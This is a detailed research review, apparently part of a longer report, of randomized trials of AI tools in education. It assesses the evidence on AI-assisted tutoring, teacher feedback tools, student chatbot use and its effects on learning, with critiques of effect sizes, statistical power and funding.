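None of the later trials in the Stanford review tested whether the Tutor CoPilot students retained what they had learned. The closest evidence comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), a British trial in which Google's LearnLM model wrote messages to students on a math platform under human tutors' supervision. Students with this support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students with only human tutors. This suggests that the benefits of AI-assisted tutoring can carry over to the next topic, but LearnLM did much more of the tutoring than Tutor CoPilot does, and the trial had only 165 students.

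### Small changes in what tutors said

Wang and colleagues trained software to classify about 241,000 tutor messages by teaching strategy. In a given message, tutors with the tool had about 10% higher odds of asking the student to explain and about 10% lower odds of giving generic praise, such as "That's a good try!" There was also some evidence that they asked more guiding questions. They gave away answers slightly less often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

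Requests to explain made up about 3% of messages, or fewer than two per session, so a 10% increase is only about one more request every six sessions. That alone is unlikely to have raised mastery by four points. The suggestions may have worked mainly by making explanations clearer, which the classification would not capture. In interviews, tutors praised how the tool worded difficult ideas, such as the difference between the mean and the median, but said some suggestions were "too smart" for the student and needed simplifying.

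Students' opinions of their sessions and tutors hardly changed, and neither did their belief that they could learn difficult math. The surveys show no sign of the fall in motivation that occurred in Türkiye, but they cover fewer than half of the sessions, and the ratings were already very high.

It is also unclear whether tutors became more skilled or only had better text to send. After the trial, the two groups of tutors rated their own ability to spot and correct mistakes similarly. A better test would take the tool away from the tutors who had used it and compare their next sessions with those of tutors who never had it. Wang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether tutors keep what they learn.

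### Summaries of students' work

Online math practice can give teachers more data than they have time to read. Lim, Worden and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI summaries help, in an eight-week trial with 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, an online math platform. All the teachers could see standard reports on their students' assignments. Those in the AI group could also request a summary that gave the average score and completion rate, common learning gaps, students who might need support, and suggestions such as which concepts to review.

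Walker and colleagues report that students in the AI group started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not significantly improve. The AI summaries also had no significant effect on the teacher activity that the platform recorded.

Teachers may have reminded students in person about missing assignments, which would explain why students did more work without any apparent change in what their teachers did on the platform. A summary that names the students who owe work makes such reminders easy, and reminders would get more work finished without necessarily teaching any math. This explanation fits the results well, but the platform's records cannot confirm it because they don't include conversations in person.

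Some students might also have learned more even if average scores did not change. Suppose 20 students complete an assignment and average 75%. A reminder then leads three weaker students to complete it too, and they average 55%. The average for completed work falls to about 72%, even though nobody has learned less and three students have had extra practice. Adjusting for students' earlier performance would reduce this problem. Lim and colleagues used a value-added measure, which normally makes this adjustment, and still found no significant improvement.

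ASSISTments also ran its own test of AI summaries, without a comparison group. Its report, *Using AI to Close Learning Gaps*, covers 246 teachers who first used the ASSISTments AI data assistant between October and December 2025, and compares how many assignments they created in the 30 days before and the 30 days after that first use.

| Teachers' usual activity | Assignments in the month before | Assignments in the month after |
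|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 assignments a month | 3 | 7 |
| 9 to 21 a month | 15 | 17 |
| 22 or more a month | 45 | 41 |

ASSISTments takes this as evidence that the assistant helps casual users most. It explains the drop among the busiest teachers by saying that they already set as much work as they can. But the same pattern could appear if the assistant had no effect. A teacher who set very few assignments in October may have been ill or between units, and would probably set more in November anyway. An unusually busy month is often followed by a quieter one. If ASSISTments grouped teachers by their activity in the month before, this regression to the mean would raise the lowest group's activity and lower the highest group's. Teachers may also have tried the assistant because they had just decided to use the platform more. The randomized trial, which found no significant change in teachers' recorded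 behavior, is better evidence, although the two tests may have used different versions of the software.

Two earlier trials suggest that telling educators which students are struggling can improve learning. Kim and colleagues (2021) gave home tutors in South Korea weekly AI reports on their students for 12 weeks. The students' academic performance improved significantly, although what the researchers called "technology overload" reduced the benefit for some tutors. In the 2018 trial of smart glasses, eight American teachers spent more time with struggling students when the glasses showed them who needed help, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed. Home tutors and teachers walking around the room can act on such information immediately, whereas a classroom teacher who reads a summary in the evening has to find time for it in the next lesson.

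### Automated comments on teachers' questions

Other research studies software that gives teachers feedback on how they talk with students. It analyzes what people said in a lesson and reports on particular habits, but does not write lesson materials or replies to students. This research began before chatbots became common.

Demszky and colleagues (2023) tested M-Powering Teachers with 414 instructors on an American online platform for high school students. After lessons, the tool gave instructors feedback on "uptake", meaning how often they built on what students said. For example, if a student says a plant died because it had no light, the instructor could build on this by asking what the plant would have done with the light, instead of replying "Good" and moving on. Over ten sessions, the feedback increased uptake by 10% and reduced instructors' talking time by 5%. Students also had a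 better experience of the program, according to the AI Hub for Education's March review.

Demszky and colleagues (2025) then ran a five-month trial in ordinary classrooms with 369 American math and science teachers. Weekly emails and an app called TeachFX gave feedback on "focusing questions", which probe what a student is thinking instead of leading the student to the answer. Teachers who received the feedback asked 20% more of these questions, but the feedback had no discernible effect on how much students talked or how well they reasoned aloud.

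A 20% increase in focusing questions may be too small to change a classroom discussion. A teacher who normally asks five in a lesson would ask one more, and in a class of 25 only one student might answer it. The same few students may also answer every question, however good it is. In one-on-one tutoring, every question goes to the student it is meant to help. This could explain why students benefited in the trials with tutors and not in the classroom trial, but the studies also measured different things. The Stanford reviews report no test scores from either trial of feedback on teachers' talk, so it is unknown whether the extra questions helped anyone learn.

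Demszky, who also worked on Tutor CoPilot, argues in the March review that tools that help teachers learn are better than tools that do tasks for them. She warns that automating tasks could weaken teachers' skills without guaranteeing good teaching. The classroom trial partly supports her view, since those teachers had to come up with the questions themselves. But it also shows that teachers can improve a specific skill without any measurable change in their students.

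### Which educators benefit

Lower-rated tutors seem to have gained most from Tutor CoPilot, whereas the Turkish chatbot harmed the students of weaker teachers. In the Aila trial, less confident teachers were among those who saved the most planning time.

| | Tutor CoPilot | Aila | Turkish chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Replying to a student in a math session | Planning lessons | Planning, homework, exams, feedback and messages |
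| Measure of the educator's skill | Company's ratings of observed sessions | Confidence and experience | Earlier results of the teacher's classes |
| Outcome | Passing a short test at the end of the session | Planning time | End-of-term exams |
| Result for less skilled educators | 9 points higher, compared with 4 on average | Larger savings | 0.129 SD lower, with no significant change on average |

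The Aila and Turkish results are compatible, because a teacher can save time and still teach a worse lesson. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill, since some teachers overrate or underrate their own teaching.

Even the contrast between Tutor CoPilot and the Turkish chatbot is less certain than it looks, because Wang and colleagues did not establish that weaker tutors gained more, though it is plausible. The nine-point gain for lower-rated tutors was statistically significant and the gains for better tutors were not, but this does not show that the gains differed. In a direct comparison that also allowed for experience, the effect was 5.9 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points smaller to 12.9 points larger. The comparison by experience is just as uncertain.

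If the contrast is real, the breadth of the task may explain part of it. Tutor CoPilot only helps tutors decide what to say next to a student working on a problem. The tutor still has to read the student's work, choose a reply and carry on the conversation. The Turkish chatbot could produce a whole lesson or exam, so teachers could hand over far more of their thinking. Aila's task is also broad, but nobody knows whether it helped or harmed the students of weaker teachers.

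Tutor CoPilot's suggestions also drew on the reasoning of experienced teachers and often replaced poor messages. A tutor who would otherwise have written "Incorrect" is unlikely to do worse by sending a sensible hint. The Virginia trial of ready-made math lessons fits this explanation, since weaker teachers gained most from lessons that specialists had written. Expert content cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Turkish chatbot drew on official curriculum materials. Those materials may have had good content but not helped teachers decide what suited a particular class.

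Short suggestions are also easier to judge. A tutor can read three replies in a few seconds, and if she picks a bad one, the student's next message will probably show it. A teacher who prints a four-page worksheet has more to check and may not discover that it was too hard until the exam. Weaker teachers are likely to miss more of the faults. But tutors also needed some judgment when they had to simplify suggestions that were "too smart".

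The timing of the tests could affect the results as much as any feature of the tools. Exit tickets came minutes after the help, while the Turkish exams came after ten weeks of teaching. A chatbot that writes clear practice problems might raise same-day quiz scores but leave students less interested and no better prepared at the end of term.

The most convincing explanation is that the effect depends on what the AI text replaces and how easily the educator can tell whether it is good. This explanation fits the gains with Tutor CoPilot and the Virginia lessons. It also fits the losses in Türkiye if weaker teachers used worse material than they would have prepared themselves. But no trial has isolated any of these causes, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues compared the whole tool with no tool, so they cannot separate the effect of the expert instructions from that of the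 button, the choice of strategies or GPT-4.

Researchers could test whether Tutor CoPilot helps more than an ordinary chatbot by giving some tutors Tutor CoPilot, some a chatbot in the same window, and others no AI. Testing whether weaker tutors gain more would require a larger trial. If the true difference in gains between the lowest- and highest-rated tutors is about six points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 12,000 sessions, roughly three times as many as in the original trial.

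## Trials in which students use AI themselves

Students can have AI do their thinking for them, much as teachers can have it write a lesson plan. If they do, their scores while using the chatbot may poorly predict how they will do on a test without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly 1,000 high school students in Türkiye practiced math in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group had a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, another had a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions, and a third had no AI. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

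| Compared with students without AI | Practice scores, with the chatbot | Later exam scores, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded chatbot | 127% higher | Little or no difference |

The 17% is a relative fall, so if students without AI averaged 60 points on the exam, those who had practiced with the plain chatbot would average about 50.

The guarded chatbot more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same as without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both chatbots were helping a great deal. It is unclear why the guarded version did not raise exam scores. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), who ran a later trial, suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realized the chatbot would not give them the answers.

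### Producing work and learning support

Walker and colleagues distinguish between using a chatbot to produce work, such as drafting an essay or solving homework problems, and using it to support learning, such as explaining an idea or guiding a student's own attempt. They found learning support more promising.

Some of the evidence on producing work could be explained by students with AI spending less time studying. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui that the review includes, 85 business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later, but they also reported spending only 3.2 hours on the presentation, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Students who spent 3.2 hours without a chatbot might have done just as badly.

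Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, recruited 211 students at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college that also paid for the study. All the students had the same limit of 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts with GPT-4o. All the students then took a short unaided test. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both unaided.

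Students who could use AI answered about 63.5% of the questions correctly on the first test, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 SD. Some of this gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules cuts the gain to 0.15 SD.

A week later, nobody broke the rules, and the AI group was 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) ahead. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.068), and the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to eight points. Some of the benefit therefore probably lasted a week.

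To see whether the type of use mattered, a research assistant read the chat logs and classified the students who had used the account. The table compares their results with those of students without AI. The numbers of students are calculated from the percentages that Contractor and Reyes report.

| How students used AI | Students | Test the same day | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
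|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help with their own work | About 43 | +0.34 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Both to help and to do the work | About 19 | +0.58 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.25 SD |
| To do the work for them | About 6 | +0.29 SD | −0.24 SD | −0.14 SD |

The bottom row is consistent with the review's distinction, but it describes only about six students. They chose to use AI that way and spent less time on the task than students who used it only for help, so they may simply have cared less. Contractor and Reyes call this evidence descriptive.

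The students in the middle row fit the distinction less well. Software that detects AI writing flagged 57% of their first essays, compared with 21% for students who used AI only for help, yet they did at least as well as that group on both tests. Having AI write part of an essay did not obviously stop them from learning, perhaps because they also asked it to explain the topic. They also knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on how well they did, so they had more reason to read what the chatbot wrote than a student doing ordinary homework.

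Better evidence comes from experiments that give students the same AI tool but randomly steer some of them toward a particular use. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering students toward doing their own thinking raised their later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish trial, in which students with the guarded chatbot scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the plain one. In one of the other two experiments, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

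These experiments compare two ways of using AI, so a gain does not show that the better way beats using no AI. In another of the four, an English trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, students aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered more of a text when they took notes while using a chatbot than when they used only the chatbot. But according to Walker and colleagues, students who took notes without a chatbot also did better than those who used only the chatbot, so the benefit may have come from the notes.

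The distinction therefore seems more useful for predicting harm than gains. Students who have AI do their work probably learn less from that work, but preventing this may only mean they learn as much as they would have without AI.

### Ten years of online math records

Experiments like these cannot show what students do with AI when no researcher is involved. In mid-2025, up to 84% of American high school students were using AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. For *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) searched 2015 to 2025 records from ALEKS, an online math platform, for effects of this use. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen.

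After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. By 2025 the relative fall was 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. Fifth graders, who have less freedom to use AI, showed no detectable change. On college placement tests, students also became relatively faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised. This is good evidence that many students were using AI.

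The evidence that students learned less is weaker. The fall of about 25% in the odds of a correct answer comes from 6,698 answers that students gave on supervised placement tests. The review's table lists 3.2 million records next to this result, but those records measure only study time. If students had answered 60% of word problems correctly before, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that only to about 53%. The confidence interval for that figure runs from about 46% to just under 60%, so the loss could be serious or almost nothing.

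On unsupervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain both a fall under supervision and a rise without it, but the two could have separate causes. If students had become worse at reading, for example, they would find word problems harder and their supervised scores would fall, while those who used AI on unsupervised tests would still get more answers right. The researchers found no sign of a decline before ChatGPT's release, which counts against this explanation, but they had too few answers to rule out a gradual decline.

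The researchers also did not observe anyone using AI, and the students whose study time they measured were not the group that took the placement tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

### Large studies in schools

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor in ordinary math classes in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in March 2026. The trial had 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, according to Walker and colleagues. The students spent one class period on NUMI, a practice platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions that a University of Toronto team built for the research. About half the students, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor that offered hints and guided them through the solution after a mistake. About a week later, students took a test with two questions on the topic they had practiced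 and two on a topic they had not.

The researchers also required some students, chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Within this group, students with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. But they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer and completed fewer questions.

A week later, students with AI did no better overall than those without it. The only sign of a gain was among students who had to get three answers in a row right. On one of the practiced questions, 40.2% of the students in this group with AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and it is one of several the researchers examined.

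A larger effect was unlikely in a single class period. For students with neither AI nor the three-in-a-row rule, practicing a topic raised the share of correct answers by only about five percentage points. An AI tutor that made the session a fifth more effective would have added about one point, too little for even this trial to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a year of AI tutoring.

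In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied longer use in the same district. The paper came out in August, after the review's search had closed. Over two school years, the researchers randomly assigned grades within 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy, an online learning platform, in daily sessions for students who were behind in math. The students also had Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year relative to scores in grades that kept their usual sessions. This is about the gain that earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

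Most students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it in the second year, the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo can be a good tutor for a keen student, but that most students do not use it that way. LA School Report described even lighter use of another AI tutoring program, which students were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

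University students' use of AI can be just as uneven. In the trial at 19 universities, about half of the instructors told Li and colleagues that use varied widely among students or depended on the situation. One said that some students used the AI a lot while the rest used it once.

Khan Academy has since redesigned its platform so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice. This may not be enough to raise scores, because the AI tutor in the NUMI trial also appeared automatically after mistakes and scores did not rise overall.

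A trial in Sierra Leone had a much better result. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 48 seventh- and eighth-grade math classes in 12 schools. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly gives students questions to answer, in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers introduced the topic and wrote the opening prompts, then students worked in pairs on a shared device before a class discussion. Among the 1,423 students who took both the first and last tests, scores rose by 0.258 SD (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

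Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini, and teachers in both groups had the same training. These are strengths, but the other classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain could also come from the devices, the pair work or the carefully planned lessons. A third group using the same lesson structure with a digital textbook would have helped separate these possible causes.

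Students who were already good at math gained the most. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average, but only 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation and weak reading or digital skills hold some students back. A tool like this could raise the average score while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students.

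Google and Fab AI also describe the average gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. The figure is so large because the conversion assumes that students in poorer countries normally progress by only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. The Hechinger Report was wary of a similar claim, that an AI tutor in a five-month Python course in Taiwan had added six to nine months of schooling. Students in that course whose software matched practice problems to their progress gained 0.15 SD relative to students who got problems in a fixed order. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the trial did not measure the benefit of having one.

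The two studies of Coursemojo, an American program for middle school English, are the weakest of the large school studies because neither used random assignment. Students answer questions about the texts in their curriculum, and AI gives them feedback and prompts. LXD Research (2025), a research company, compared sixth-graders in Tennessee who used the program with similar students who did not. According to Evidence for ESSA, a website that reviews school programs, the analysis covered 2,045 students in 12 schools, and Coursemojo users scored 0.12 SD higher on the state test and 0.10 and 0.04 SD higher on two other reading tests.

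In Texas, LXD Research (2025) compared two schools that used Coursemojo with 11 that did not; the review lists 2,771 students. Students with Coursemojo scored 10.5 points higher on the state test, but the groups did not differ significantly on another standard test. Because only two schools used Coursemojo, an unusually good English department in one of them could explain the whole difference on the state test, however many students took it.

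| | AI compared with | Effect on learning | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUMI, Tennessee | The same platform without AI | No overall gain after a week | Mainly University of Toronto researchers, with money from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research center J-PAL |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual sessions for students who were behind | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Oreopoulos and Low, with the same funders |
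| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | 0.258 SD | Google and the organization Fab AI, with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation |
| Coursemojo, Tennessee and Texas | Usual English lessons | 0.12 SD on Tennessee's state test and 10.5 points on Texas's | LXD Research, in reports that Coursemojo publishes on its website |

### Educational tools and general chatbots

The evidence is mixed on whether AI tools sold to schools teach better than a general chatbot, as the companies that sell them often say. The guarded chatbot in Türkiye did better than the plain one, but two newer trials in the review do not show the same advantage.

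In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao and colleagues (2026) had American college students study a textbook chapter on combining words and pictures in teaching materials. GPT-5 gave all of them feedback on practice tasks. One group got the correct answer and an explanation straight away. The other first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling. Among the 199 students, those who saw the answer straight away scored higher on the final test. Those who got hints first felt more encouraged and independent but said the work took more mental effort.

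Students in the trial by Cao and colleagues saw the immediate answers only after submitting their own, whereas students with the plain chatbot in Türkiye could ask for the solution before trying the problem. Cao and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of feedback, neither of which let students skip the task, although Walker and colleagues liken the immediate answers to those of a general chatbot.

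This difference could explain the two trials' conflicting results. A student who reads a solution after making a mistake can see where she went wrong, but she may learn very little if she reads it before trying the problem. The NUMI results fit this explanation, since students without AI saw a worked solution after each mistake and learned about as much overall as those with the AI tutor.

Direct evidence on whether trying a task before seeing AI help affects learning is weak. In an American trial by Singh and colleagues, 97 graduate students practiced writing hints about errors in code. Some could see AI hints at any time, some only after submitting their own, and others had no AI. The three groups' later test results did not differ significantly, but with about 32 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only very large differences.

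In *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. According to the review, 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 studied physics or English with the chatbot. One version added prompts about why the material was useful, another added prompts about study strategies, and the third was standard ChatGPT. Neither addition significantly improved interest, effort or knowledge, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to students.

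With about 80 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 SD. The result is still plausible, because reminders to plan studying don't help a student understand a force diagram, whereas the hints in Türkiye drew on what teachers knew about the problems.

A newer trial slightly favors a specialized tool. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system that teaches through realistic situations. In a trial with about 111 people, test scores rose by 22.8 percentage points with this system, 18.5 with a chatbot that acted as a teacher and 15.7 with a plain chatbot. Four weeks later, the system's lead over the plain chatbot had shrunk from about seven points to four, and a four-point lead could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The system's advantage came mostly from scenario questions, while scores on open-ended questions rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

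The label "educational" is therefore weak evidence that students will learn more from a product. A school choosing one could check whether students can get a full answer before they try the problem, and whether the help addresses the mistake they made.

### Why the results look inconsistent

Some of the inconsistency is probably chance. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other AI trials in which students took the tests without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This average may be too high if researchers are more likely to publish gains. Even if every tool truly raised scores by 0.19 SD, small trials would give mixed results. With 40 students in each of two groups and no data on earlier scores, only about one trial in eight would find a significant gain.

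Four of the trials that Walker and colleagues cite as finding no immediate learning benefit had 50 to 124 participants, split into two or three groups. By the standard formula, trials of this size can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.6 SD.

Results also depend on what the comparison group does. The largest gains often come from trials that compare AI with ordinary lessons or unguided study, as in Sierra Leone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a similar gain, about a third of an SD, for English students who used an AI tutor called Medly instead of their usual revision for GCSE science exams, which they take at about 16. Many students dropped out of that trial, so the estimate is provisional.

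Gains tend to be smaller when the comparison group also has good materials. NUMI's AI tutor was compared with videos and worked solutions. In a trial by Taneja and colleagues, biology students who used an illustrated AI tool scored no higher than those who searched a digital textbook. A school that already has good practice software should therefore expect a smaller gain from adding AI than the Sierra Leone result suggests.

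Students can misjudge how much AI helps them learn. In the Middlebury trial, students who had not used AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the estimated effect. The English students in the note-taking trial preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, although those who used only the chatbot learned least.

### Short follow-ups and older models

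Most of these trials tested students immediately or within about a week. The longest gap was 45 days, in the Brazilian trial, which found a loss. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years, but students were still using the program when they took the tests, so the results do not show what they would remember after stopping.

Early gains may also fade during a course. In a trial with 28,833 participants, Ozturk and colleagues sent personalized AI messages with feedback and study advice to students in an online economics course in Türkiye. Walker and colleagues report modestly higher midterm scores but no significant effect on the final exam. The messages also led more students to take the final. If those extra students were weaker than average, their scores could have hidden a small gain.

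The models tested are also becoming outdated. Bastani and colleagues first posted their results on GPT-4 in July 2024, and both the Middlebury and German chatbot trials used GPT-4o. Students in Sierra Leone switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Rismanchian and colleagues note that newer systems can read images and control a web browser, so graph problems may become easier for students to hand over to AI.

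Researchers can partly keep up with new AI models by adding them while a trial is running. *StudentBench* (2026) does this in a trial of tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. It compares AI tutoring with human tutoring and no tutoring. Gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent. Students in the AI group are randomly assigned to different models, including new ones as they become available, so the trial can also test whether newer models teach better.
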